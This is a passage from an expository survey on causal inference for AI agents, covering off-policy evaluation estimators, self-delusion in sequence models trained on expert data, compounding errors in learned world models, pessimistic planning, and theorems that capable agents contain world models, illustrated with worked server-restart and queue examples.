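Another method is to train a model that predicts the outcome from the situation and the action, then average its predictions for the actions that the new policy would take. This direct method avoids large weights, but any error in the model carries over into the estimate. A doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the weights to correct them:

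estimate = average of [prediction for the new policy's action + weight × (actual outcome − prediction for the action taken)]

Suppose the model does not use load and predicts a 34% chance of failure after any restart. It then predicts 136 failures after restarts at high load, 24 fewer than occurred, and 34 at low load, 24 more than occurred. Weighting these errors by 1.25 and 5 gives a correction of (24 × 1.25 − 24 × 5) ÷ 1,000, or −9 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 34% to 25%.

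Now suppose the model is right but the weights are wrong, because someone assumed that operators restart the server half the time at either load. Every restart then has a weight of 2. The model's errors average zero at each load, so they still average zero after weighting.

| Estimated failure rate of always restarting | Correct weights | Every restart weighted 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction model | 25% | 25% |
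| Model that ignores load | 25% | 34% |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports the same pattern in a simulation of a home-visiting programme. The average error was indistinguishable from zero when one of the two parts was wrong, but clearly different from zero when both were. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) compared estimates of how well different policies choose software tools with the results of running those policies. The doubly robust estimator had the smallest average error of four methods in all nine conditions. For example, with a linear prediction model, its error was 0.019, compared with 0.040 for importance weighting and 0.104 for the direct method.

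This protection matters because the old policy's probabilities are often unknown. When Li estimated them from the data instead of using the true values, the share of settings in which importance weighting was off by more than 10% rose from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%. The error of the doubly robust estimates hardly changed. Li's simulated old policies were hard to reconstruct, so the increase might be smaller with simpler ones.

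Poor estimates of these probabilities can also hide the problem. Giving every restart in the server example a weight of 2 would produce an effective sample of 500 instead of the correct 320. Li found that when a single overall rate replaced the true probabilities, importance weighting was least accurate where the effective sample looked largest.

### Actions nobody took

All of these methods need overlap, meaning that the old policy took each relevant action at least some of the time in every relevant kind of situation. Suppose nobody had ever restarted the server at low load. The high-load half of cases would contribute 0.5 × 40% = 20 percentage points to the failure rate of always restarting. The low-load half could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points, so the rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, and more records of the same kind would not narrow this range. Never restarting has a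 failure rate of 40%, which falls within the range, so the software could not determine which policy was better.

The methods would still produce precise-looking numbers. Plain importance weighting would give 20%, because it would count no failures at low load. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead would give 40%, the high-load rate. A prediction model's answer would depend on how it extended the high-load results to low load. A model in which a restart always cuts failures by a third would predict 26.7%, and one in which a restart always cuts them by 20 percentage points would predict 20%. A doubly robust estimator could not correct either prediction at low load, because the records contain no low-load restarts.

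An assumption that can be justified by reasons other than the records may be enough to choose an action. If engineers know that a restart never makes a failure more likely at low load, then the failure rate after a restart at low load is at most 20%. Always restarting would then result in failure 20% to 30% of the time, which is better than never restarting.

*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) tested what happens when a new policy recommends items that the old one never showed. The direct method overestimated performance so much that it flagged none of the unsafe policies. The doubly robust estimator also overestimated it, since it relied on the same predictions for the new items. The estimates from importance weighting varied too much to be useful.

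Overlap also fails when the old policy always picks the same action in a given situation. In the advertising auctions that Yeom and colleagues studied, the ad with the highest score always wins. Plain importance weighting then credits the new policy with no clicks on ads that the old policy did not show, so the new policy can never appear better than the old one. Because the scores of rival ads vary from auction to auction, Yeom and colleagues estimated the chance that an ad with a given score would win. This makes the weights usable, but only if their model of the rivals' scores is accurate.

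### Reasons missing from the records

Now suppose that operators saw the load but did not record it. The records would show only that 34% of restarts and 28% of other cases ended in failure. The best available estimate of the operators' restart probability would be 50% in every case, so importance weighting would give a 34% failure rate for always restarting, as would the direct method and the doubly robust estimator. All three would be missing the load, so their agreement would not be evidence that they were right.

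Without further assumptions, the data would show only that 17% of all cases had a restart and then failed. Restarting the half of cases that had no restart could have added 0 to 50 percentage points, so the failure rate of always restarting could be between 17% and 67%. By the same reasoning, the failure rate of never restarting could be between 14% and 64%.

Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *JUBILEE*, reproduced the problem in a simulation of debt collection with a million loans per run. Hidden factors, such as how hard a borrower finds it to pay, affected both repayment and how the lender contacted the borrower. They used standard methods to estimate the value of sending someone to visit each borrower, then simulated that policy to find its true value. The estimates were about a fifth too low, even though those from the simplest versions of the methods agreed to within about two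 dollars per loan. When the hidden factors affected repayment but not the lender's choices, the doubly robust estimate had no detectable average error.

More flexible prediction models did not fix the error, and the usual error margins did not reveal it. When the hidden factors influenced the lender's choices, the 90% intervals from the simpler doubly robust estimator mostly missed the true value, though they usually contained it otherwise.

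Random choices removed the large error. In 8% of eligible cases, the simulated lender picked a contact method and discount at random, so hidden factors could not influence the choice. Estimates from these cases showed no clear bias, but their intervals were about three times as wide. Fewer than 1,500 of the roughly 59,000 random decisions matched any one policy being tested.

### How accurate are the estimates in practice?

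Most tests of off-policy evaluation use simulations because the true value is known. Yeom and colleagues also compared their estimates with a real two-week experiment at NAVER, a South Korean internet company, which ran two click-prediction models on live traffic. Their method correctly predicted whether the new model would raise or lower the click rate 92.9% of the time, compared with 78.6% for a method that made stronger assumptions about rival bids. These percentages correspond to 13 and 11 days out of 14, so the advantage is modest, and the two methods had almost the same average error. The direction can also be easy to predict. In the simulated auctions, all six new strategies were better than the old one, and even the plain weights gave the right direction every time, despite their enormous errors.

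Medicine seldom allows such a direct comparison. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea to train programs to choose among six drug strategies. The effective sample size for importance weighting was only 0.21% of the actual sample, so Rhee relied mainly on fitted Q-evaluation, which learns a separate value function for the policy under test. The programs' own learned action values were 5 to 131 times as large as the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation.

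On one measure of success, the learned policy appeared to beat the physicians by 0.0101, where one step on a standard disability score is worth 0.167. The difference was highly significant by the usual statistical test, but the measure depended heavily on how ill patients were on arrival. When Rhee subtracted the part of the outcome that was predictable from patients' initial condition, the advantage fell to 0.0025, which was not distinguishable from zero. Rhee estimated that the subtraction may also have removed up to 27% of any real benefit, but that would not explain most of the drop.

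### Learning from one's own actions

An agent that learns from its own exploratory actions can avoid hidden confounding. Suppose the software cannot measure the load and restarts the server at random in half of all cases. Its restarts are then equally common at high and low load. The server fails after 25% of restarts and in 40% of the other cases, and these are the correct failure rates with and without a restart, with no adjustment needed. If the software can measure the load and uses it to decide when to restart, the load is in its records and it can adjust for it.

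*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* argues that any program that can see what its own choices depend on can learn from its past actions what another action would do. In the paper's example, an injured hockey player may shoot less often and also miss more. The player can account for the injury when learning from past shots, but a coach who does not know about it may misjudge the value of shooting.

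When a learner sees everything that the people it learns from saw, it can't be misled by information that only they had. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned from the recorded games of strong human players. Both the players and the program could see the whole board. By contrast, an agent that learns by exploring must sometimes take the worse action to find out that it is worse.

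Imitation is less effective when the people being imitated saw more than the imitator. A program that copied the operators without seeing the load would restart the server in half of cases, chosen at random. Its failure rate would be 32.5%, compared with the operators' 31%, because it would copy how often they restarted the server but not when.

Extra information can mislead an imitator too. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the standard example of a self-driving car that can see a brake light on its dashboard. In the training data, the light is on whenever the driver is already braking, so the car may learn to brake only when the light is on.

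### Sequence models that treat their own outputs as evidence

A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. A developer can turn a sequence model into an agent by training it on records of an expert's actions and their results, then having it carry out the action it predicts the expert would take next.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how a model trained on an expert's choices can wrongly predict the outcomes of its own. Suppose one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices, but not told where the prize is, correctly learns that each box is equally likely to be opened and that the opened box always holds the prize. If the model now picks box 1, it predicts a prize with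 certainty, although the real chance is 50%, because it treats its own guess as the choice of someone who knew. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

The same thing happens with the server if a sequence model learns from records that leave out the load. Of the recorded restarts, 80% happened at high load. After generating a restart of its own, the model predicts a 34% chance of failure, as though the restart were a sign of high load. The real chance is 25%. If it does not restart the server, it predicts 28%, when the real chance is 40%. Hidden confounding causes the same errors in off-policy evaluation, but here the model makes them about its own actions.

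The remedy is to treat the model's past actions as interventions. Let θ stand for whatever the expert knew and the model does not. Ordinary prediction updates beliefs about θ in this way:

belief in θ ∝ prior × P(results | θ, actions) × P(expert's actions | θ)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". When the model itself chose the actions, it must drop the last factor, because the actions did not depend on θ. The model can then learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them. In the box example, the chance of a prize stays at 50% until the model looks inside.

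*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with five slot machines. One pays out three quarters of the time and the others a quarter of the time. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model trained to imitate the expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing. It should lower its belief that machine 3 is best from 20% to about 8%. If it also counts its own choice as evidence, it raises that belief to 33%. Each further loss on machine 3 would then double the model's odds that machine 3 is best rather than any particular other machine, so no run of losses would lead the model to give it up.

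Ortega and colleagues saw this behaviour in simulations. In one run, a model that treated its own actions as evidence chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although it won only five times and machine 1 was the best. Models that treated their actions as interventions tried more machines at first and then mostly settled on machine 1.

Removing the last factor requires a causal model that includes θ, which a network trained only to predict the next item may not have. Ortega and colleagues therefore proposed a training method called counterfactual teaching. The model acts, and an expert who knows θ then reveals what they would have done at that point. Training moves the model towards the expert's answer, but the sequence continues from the model's own action. The expert must therefore be available during training. Recordings alone are not enough, however many there are, because a recording does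 not show what would have followed a different action, and another recording that starts with the model's action may come from a case with a different θ.

Vuorio and colleagues found a way to avoid consulting the expert. Their agent first explores the environment and learns to infer θ from how the environment responds. It then labels the expert's recordings with the inferred values and learns what the expert does for each value of θ. They also proved that recordings alone can be enough, but only if θ stays fixed throughout each recording and the recordings are endless, with every action tried in every state infinitely often.

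A simpler remedy is to train the model further on the results of its own actions. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues tested this in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), using a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings were always the same and five varied from game to game. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code, so it came to expect the lock to open once it had set the switches. After further training on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures, a measure of this false confidence fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model had become better at predicting whether its attempt had worked, though it opened the lock about as often as before (17% of the time, compared with 16%).

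Douglas and colleagues identified a related error about future actions. In one game, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Among players who pick at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model trained on their games and asked to play like a winner will therefore usually start with a heart, even though it would always win after starting with a diamond, because it would then pick two more. Its first pick reflects how the random players would continue, rather than how it would continue itself. The researchers proved that repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games leads to the best strategy, provided the original players sometimes tried every action.

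It is harder to establish how much self-delusion affects language models. Ortega and colleagues expected the effect to be small when the text already reveals most of what its author knew. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model guessing that someone called Maxwell wrote a research paper. People who write such a statement have usually checked it, so the model may then treat its own guess as a fact.

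Experiments have found behaviour of this kind. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that language models doing long tasks became more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, and that larger models did not solve this. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed failed attempts at a problem in the input of 11 models. Performance dropped by 10–20%, and the new errors were similar in structure to the old ones. The effect persisted even when a model had correctly recognised that an attempt was wrong. Self-delusion would help to explain these results, but so would a general tendency to continue patterns in the input.

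Training a model on artificial mistakes seems to be a poor substitute for training it on its own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into worked solutions and trained models to notice and correct them. The models improved little even on simple tasks, and after catching an error of their own they often repeated it. The inserted errors differed from the models' own, and Wu and colleagues think this helps explain why reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs has worked better.

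## How do learned world models predict the results of untried actions?

A world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Unlike a sequence model trained to imitate an expert, it does not also predict the action. Instead, a separate procedure called a planner uses the world model's predictions to choose what to do. The planner can query the model about any action, including one that nobody has taken in that state, and the model will always return a prediction, whether or not its training data support one.

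### Training a model and rolling it forward

Suppose a company wants software to control the queue of requests waiting at a server. Each minute, the software can add a spare machine or leave things as they are. The records consist of transitions, each made up of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average of

(predicted next state − actual next state)²

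The planner then compares sequences of actions:

1. It picks a candidate sequence, such as "add the machine now, then do nothing for two minutes".
2. The model predicts the state after the first action.
3. The model takes that prediction as its new starting state and predicts the state after the second action, and so on to the end of the sequence.
4. The planner scores the predicted states, for example by the length of the final queue.
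5. It repeats this for many sequences and chooses the one with the best score.

*Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* 

A 2026 paper describes step 3 as the conventional design and notes that it makes every later prediction depend on the earlier ones. Planners usually can't try every sequence, so many use the cross-entropy method. They sample sequences at random, keep the few that score best, sample new ones close to those, and repeat.

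Suppose the queue holds 100 requests and grows by 10% a minute, and the spare machine removes 20 requests each minute it runs. If the model has learned these rates correctly, it predicts a queue of 133 after three minutes without the machine. Running the machine only in the first minute gives 109, and running it only in the third gives 113. The planner can therefore work out that acting early is better, even if the records contain none of these sequences.

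An agent can also practise inside the model instead of planning at every step. According to Zidan and colleagues, Ha and Schmidhuber showed in 2018 that an agent can learn to act entirely within simulations that its own model generates.

When the observations are camera images, most recent models first compress each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and then predict future latent states. If a model compresses every image to the same numbers, its predictions are always correct but useless, because they are the same for every action. In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one model on prediction error alone. Planning with it succeeded 2% of the time on a task of pushing a block into place, compared with 3% for random actions. Developers therefore add a second training objective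 that keeps the latent states distinct.

### Small errors grow

Suppose the model's prediction for the queue is 2 requests too high each minute. The second prediction starts from a queue that is already 2 too long. At 10% growth those 2 become 2.2, and the model adds another 2, so the error is now 4.2. In general, if each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most L, the error after H steps is at most

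ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

With ε = 2, the limits are as follows.

| L | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 60 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 32 | 329 |

Long predictions can be reliable when the system settles down by itself, because old errors fade, but a model with the same one-step accuracy is of little use after 30 steps if the system amplifies small differences.

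*Beyond a single latent space* (2026) sets out the conditions for a bound of this kind. The limit L must hold at the states the model predicts as well as at recorded ones. The value of ε is also uncertain for an untried action, because developers can measure one-step error only on recorded transitions.

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves that errors in a plan's total reward can grow faster still, with the square of the number of steps. With L = 1, the errors in successive queue lengths are 2, 4, 6 and so on, so the total is off by 110 over ten minutes and by 420 over twenty.

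A world model's errors can compound when its predictions are fed back in as input. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) illustrates this with six simulated robot tasks. With one common design, several predicted image sequences had drifted substantially by step 50, and all three from one group of tasks were severely corrupted by step 100. A model trained with a method meant to limit compounding errors degraded less. Another remedy is to predict a distant state directly, without the intermediate predictions. For models of text-based environments, *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that this was more accurate over long horizons than recursive prediction with the same data and training.

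A lower one-step error does not guarantee better plans either. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) compared three trained versions of a small world model whose one-step errors differed sevenfold. The task was to move a dot to a target in an arena of two rooms joined by a door. The table shows how often planning succeeded when the target was the dot's position 25 or 100 steps later in a recording.

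| Version | 25 steps later | 100 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 94% | 26% |
| Middle | 84% | 14% |
| Least accurate | 78% | 80% |

For the distant targets, the two more accurate versions left the dot farther from its goal, on average, than random actions did. This is one simple task, with 50 attempts per figure and a single training run per version, so the exact ranking may not mean much. The distant targets were also unusual, since nearly all were places where the program that made the recordings ran out of time before reaching its own goal. But the reversal is far too large to come from the choice of attempts alone.

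### Fitting the records without learning what actions do

To choose between two actions, a planner needs the difference between their results. Training never measures that difference, because each transition shows the result of one action only. Suppose the operators always added the spare machine when the queue exceeded 100, and never otherwise. A model could learn either of these rules:

- The queue grows by 10%, and the spare machine removes 20 requests.
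- The queue grows by 10%, and 20 requests disappear whenever it exceeds 100.

Both fit the records perfectly, but under the second, the spare machine never makes any difference. This is the problem of missing overlap again, and a low training error does not reveal it.

Even with varied records, training does little to make a model learn the effects of actions if those effects are small. Most of the next video frame follows from the current one. If actions account for 1% of the variation in the next state, a model that doesn't use them can still predict the other 99%.

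Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, proposed a test that targets the difference directly. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when an agent takes action a in state s. The tester changes the action by a small amount δ, and the true effect of the change is

Δ = f(s, a + δ) − f(s, a)

The model's predictions for the same two actions give a predicted effect, Δ̂. The score is

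‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ ÷ ‖Δ‖

where the bars stand for the size of the difference. A score of 0 means that the model predicted the effect exactly, and a model that ignores the action scores 1. Any constant error in the predicted states cancels out in the subtraction.

Gaggar and colleagues took an existing robot world model and retrained only the part that predicts the next state. They did this three times, each time with 100,000 interactions from a different source. The first set came from an expert program's demonstrations, the second from the same program with random noise added to its actions, and the third from moving the robot arm over a uniform grid. They then changed single actions in 50 new runs of each of two simulated tasks and measured the results five steps after the change.

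| Task | Training data | State error | Action-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube | Demonstrations | 0.039 | 0.72 |
| Push a cube | Demonstrations with noise | 0.033 | 0.62 |
| Push a cube | Grid | 0.135 | 2.28 |
| Insert a peg | Demonstrations | 0.154 | 1.39 |
| Insert a peg | Demonstrations with noise | 0.120 | 0.75 |
| Insert a peg | Grid | 0.218 | 1.53 |

Gaggar and colleagues describe the two models trained on demonstrations as having similar state error, and report that the one trained with noise was about 16% better at predicting the effects of changed actions in the pushing task and 48% better in the peg task. (The rounded scores above give 14% and 46%.) But the state errors also differ, by 15% in the pushing task and 22% in the peg task, so the new test adds little to what state error already showed in the pushing task. Its added value is clearer in the peg task after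 a single step, where both models had a state error of 0.025 but their action-effect scores were 0.89 and 0.65.

Noisy data did not help in every task. In the pushing task, the model trained with noise scored worse than 1 both one step and ten steps after the change, while the model trained on plain demonstrations stayed below 1. The test requires resetting the world to exactly the same state and acting again, which is possible only in simulation. Gaggar and colleagues did not measure whether a better score leads to better plans.

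Wang, Gao and colleagues examined how a world model's errors could mislead a planner. They kept the start and end of a recorded transition fixed and searched for a nearby action that the model predicted would lead closer to the recorded end than the real action would. They found such actions in all four simulated environments they tested. When they carried out these actions in the simulator, the results were farther from the recorded end, so a planner trying to reach that end would have preferred the wrong action.

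Wang and colleagues' remedy is an extra training penalty that needs no new data. At each training step, the method makes a small change to each recorded action in the direction that most reduces the prediction error. If the altered actions have a lower average error than the real ones, training penalises the difference. They added the penalty to two existing models and tested each on six versions of the tasks. Planning succeeded more often in all 12 comparisons, with gains of 0.2 to 13.8 percentage points. They repeated the planning with five random seeds but evaluated only one trained copy of each model, so some of the smaller gains could be due to luck in training.

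The misleading actions are also useful to try. The researchers started with models trained on 5% of the data, ran these actions in the simulator, and added the results to the training set. This improved planning more than adding the same number of random variations did.

### One mechanism per variable

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) points out that an ordinary world model needs no causal machinery if the state includes every confounder and the data are varied enough. Getting enough data is difficult. A system with ten on-off settings has 1,024 possible states, and each may respond differently to each action.

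A structural causal model needs less data because it gives each variable its own mechanism. If each of the ten settings depends on only three others, each mechanism has to cover eight combinations, or 80 for the whole system. An action replaces the mechanism of the variable it sets and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the number of machines affects the queue, the cache size affects memory use, and the queue and memory use together affect failures. If the records include changes to the number of machines and changes to the cache size, but never both at once, a modular model can still predict the effect of changing both by combining mechanisms it learned separately. This works only if the other mechanisms stay the same when the agent acts. If both settings fed into the same mechanism, the model would still need data on how that mechanism responds to the combination.

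Madapathi tested how much this helps a planner avoid harmful actions in seven randomly generated causal systems, five with 10 variables and two with 20. Each variable's next value depended on the current values of its causes, plus noise. The training data were 10,000 steps, and in about half of them one randomly chosen variable was set to a random value.

The planner then faced 300 situations per system, each with six candidate actions. It simulated each candidate for three steps and discarded any predicted to push a designated safety variable over a threshold. It chose the remaining candidate with the best predicted effect on a goal variable, or took no action if none remained. In a quarter of the situations, every candidate was unsafe. The safety variable was the one with the most direct and indirect causes, so the planner had to predict indirect effects to succeed.

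The modular model learned which variables affect which, with one small neural network for each variable. Madapathi compared it with three models that treat the action as just another input: a simple network working on a latent state, a recurrent network similar to those in a well-known family of world models called Dreamer, and a small Transformer. Each of these also ran in a second version, in which outside code forced the variables an action sets to take the right values. The violation rates are on a scale that allows for the difficulty of each system:

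(planner's rate − oracle's rate) ÷ (no-model rate − oracle's rate)

The oracle plans with the true equations, and the no-model planner assumes that nothing will change. If the oracle chose unsafe actions 10% of the time and the no-model planner chose them 30% of the time, a planner with a rate of 15% would score 0.25.

| System | Variables set by each action | Modular model | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
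| 10 variables | 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables | 2 (never in training) | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables | 1 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 20 variables | 2 (never in training) | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The first difference could be due to chance, since the modular model was safer in only 8 of 15 matched runs. For the two-variable actions on the smaller systems, it was safer than every alternative in at least 13 of 15 runs. It also predicted the state three steps ahead more accurately in all 396 matched comparisons. On the 10-variable systems, it recovered the causal graph perfectly.

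Madapathi then removed parts of the design to see which mattered. Letting the networks learn what "setting a variable" means, instead of building it in, barely changed the result (0.26 instead of 0.25). Removing the pressure to find few causes per variable raised the score for two-variable actions on the larger systems from 0.40 to 0.53. When the outside code gave the other models the right meaning for actions, their scores on the larger systems improved by 0.15 to 0.25, so much of their disadvantage came from how they represented actions.

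The modular design failed when it had to learn its own variables. An encoder turned the observations into latent factors, and the model applied an action on variable 3 to factor 3, but nothing in training ensured that the two corresponded. The resulting planner was the worst of all, scoring 0.68 on the smaller systems and 0.90 on the larger ones, where 1 means no better than ignoring the action. Its one-step predictions on the smaller systems were nearly as good as those of the other models, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the fault. The problem may be solvable, since *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) reports that adding a causal module to several existing latent models made their predictions about alternative actions more consistent.

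An earlier version of Madapathi's study reported a much larger benefit, with 36 times fewer violations than the Transformer (0.5% compared with 18%). Madapathi withdrew that claim after finding that the model had learned an empty graph in every run, meaning that no variable in its learned graph affected any other. The test also didn't require a planner to predict indirect effects, because each action directly set the safety or goal variable. In addition, the unsafe values lay outside the range used in training. When Madapathi moved them inside that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

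The corrected results come from conditions that suit the modular model. The simulated systems have the same form as its equations, and the model has data on every variable and is given the variable that each action sets. Even with the true graph, it performed much worse than the oracle because it still had to estimate the mechanisms from noisy data.

### Why a planner finds its model's mistakes

Suppose 100 actions are equally good, and the model's prediction for each has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The errors average zero, but the planner picks the action with the highest prediction, and that prediction is too high by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. This overestimate grows as the planner searches more actions, from about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 actions to about 3.9 with 10,000.

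If the actions' true values vary as much as the prediction errors do, the search helps somewhat. The best-looking of 100 actions then appears about 3.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and half of that advantage is real.

A planner that picks the action with the highest predicted value tends to pick one that the model overestimates. Untried actions make this worse because predictions about them tend to have larger errors. If 10 of 100 equally good actions are untried and their errors are three times as large, the planner will choose an untried action about nine times in ten.

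*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this model exploitation. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* uses an older phrase, "hallucinating value", for plans that score well in the model but would never succeed in reality. The same selection occurs when a program learns action values and keeps choosing the action with the highest value. This may partly explain why Rhee's programs for stroke treatment gave their own choices such high values.

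### Ensembles and pessimism

One way to detect unreliable predictions is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points. Such a group is called an ensemble. Where there are many similar transitions, the models should agree, and where each is extrapolating, they will often differ. Suppose five models predict these rewards for two actions:

| Action | Predictions | Average | Standard deviation | Average minus standard deviation |
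|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 | 10 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| B | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 12 | 5.7 | 6.3 |

A planner that uses the averages chooses B. A pessimistic planner subtracts a penalty for disagreement and chooses A.

Pessimism is most useful in offline reinforcement learning, where a program has to learn from fixed records and cannot try anything out. The argument for it is short. Suppose that for every action the penalty is at least as large as the prediction's error. The planner chooses action a because its penalised score is at least as high as that of the truly best action, b. Then

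true value of a ≥ prediction for a − penalty for a ≥ prediction for b − penalty for b ≥ true value of b − 2 × penalty for b

So the planner loses at most twice the penalty on the best action. The penalties on the other actions don't affect this limit, however large they are. If the records contain many examples of the best action, the planner loses little by being pessimistic. If nobody has tried it, the guarantee is nearly useless, and the planner will probably choose a familiar action instead. In the example, if B would actually have earned 12, the planner loses 2 by choosing A, and no later record will reveal the loss.

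The guarantee also depends on the penalty being large enough, and a penalty based on ensemble disagreement can be too small. All five models may extrapolate in the same wrong way because they have the same design. They will also share any bias from a confounder missing from the records. Multiplying the penalty by a larger number gives more protection but rules out more good actions, and that number is hard to choose without trying the resulting policies. An ensemble of five also takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single model.

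Another precaution is to keep rollouts short, so that errors have less time to grow. The agent then needs another way to estimate what happens after the rollout ends, usually a value function, which has errors of its own. But in the robot tasks of *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, longer rollouts produced better policies within the range tested, probably because those tasks give a reward only for success, which short rollouts seldom reached. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* concludes that none of the available remedies eliminates compounding errors.

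### Does a capable agent need a world model?

Many agents learn which action to take, or how valuable each action is, without a separate world model that predicts the next state. But two theorems show that an agent must have learned the equivalent of a model if it performs well enough in enough different situations.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, considered an agent that makes good decisions even after something changes its environment. Their method works out what the agent has learned from the points at which its decision switches. Suppose a program predicts whether a server will fail and earns a point for being right. It learns that someone will restart the server with probability p and will otherwise disable it. In the earlier example, the server fails after 25% of restarts made regardless of load, so the chance of failure is

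0.25 × p + (1 − p)

This equals one half when p is two thirds, so a program that always makes the best prediction will predict failure when p is below two thirds and no failure when it is above. An observer who sees only those predictions can find the switching point and calculate the 25%, which answers an interventional question that the program may never have been asked.

Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all environments, an agent's best decisions under all such changes determine the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its reward. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition that, to keep the reward high whatever changes, the agent must take account of what directly affects the reward, what affects those things, and so on. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best,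 an observer can recover an approximate model from them, which may miss weak causal links.

The assumptions are strong. The agent must cope with every change that sets or shifts any single variable, and with every random mixture of such changes. The original theorem also assumed that the agent's decisions could not affect the environment, as with a program that only makes predictions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed that restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

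Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that can pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must achieve every such goal with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine an estimate of the probability P that any given action leads from one given state to another, with an error of at most

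√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses goals that let the agent choose between two ways to succeed. Suppose an action works 35% of the time. If the agent first presses a left button, it succeeds if the action works at most k times in the next 20 attempts. If it first presses a right button, it succeeds if the action works more than k times. The right button is the better choice when k is 6 or less, and the left button is better when k is 7 or more. Dividing the switching point of 7 by 20 gives 0.35, the action's success rate.

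If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.1 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501. But an agent can still be badly wrong about rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, goals of 101 steps allow an error of nearly 0.005, about five times that probability. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions without having learned that an action occasionally causes a disaster.

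The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent fully observes, where every state is reachable from every other. It doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next state. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such an agent can reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it always chooses the best action. They also tested a version of the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main condition. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they were more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals.

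*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they see only in part. The second extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains that the goals in the proof refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. After the first step, moving at random is also the best way to pursue those goals, because the agent has no deadline.

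All these theorems assume that an agent is competent and derive what it must have learned. They do not show that training will produce such an agent or, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, that the agent uses this information to plan. Richens and Everitt conclude that no method can guarantee good decisions after every change if the training data do not determine the causal structure.

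## How well do language models foresee the results of actions?

A language model is trained on descriptions of far more actions than any agent could try. For example, people have deleted the wrong folder and posted the error message, or changed a setting and published the result. A program built on such a model can use these accounts to predict what deleting a folder would do without deleting it.

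### What text can teach about interventions

Reading is passive, and passive data alone do not determine the effects of actions, but text often describes experiments that other people ran. A model could learn only P(y | a) from the clinic's records, but it could get an estimate of P(y | do(a)) from a report on a trial that assigned the treatments at random. Bug reports and program logs similarly describe what happened after somebody changed one thing.

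Written accounts of actions and their results are an uneven sample. People often leave out why they acted, and the missing reason may be a confounder. They also write more about striking results than ordinary ones, and some results are never published, such as how a particular company's private server responds to an unusual command.

Text can also teach a model to discover the effects of actions by experimenting. In 2023, Lampinen and colleagues trained agents only to imitate recordings of an expert who first ran experiments and then used the results to reach a goal. In new situations, the agents ran their own experiments, which gave them information that passive data lack, and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Language models could do something similar after seeing a few worked examples with explanations. An agent that cannot experiment before it acts still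 has to rely on prediction.

### Simulating the next state

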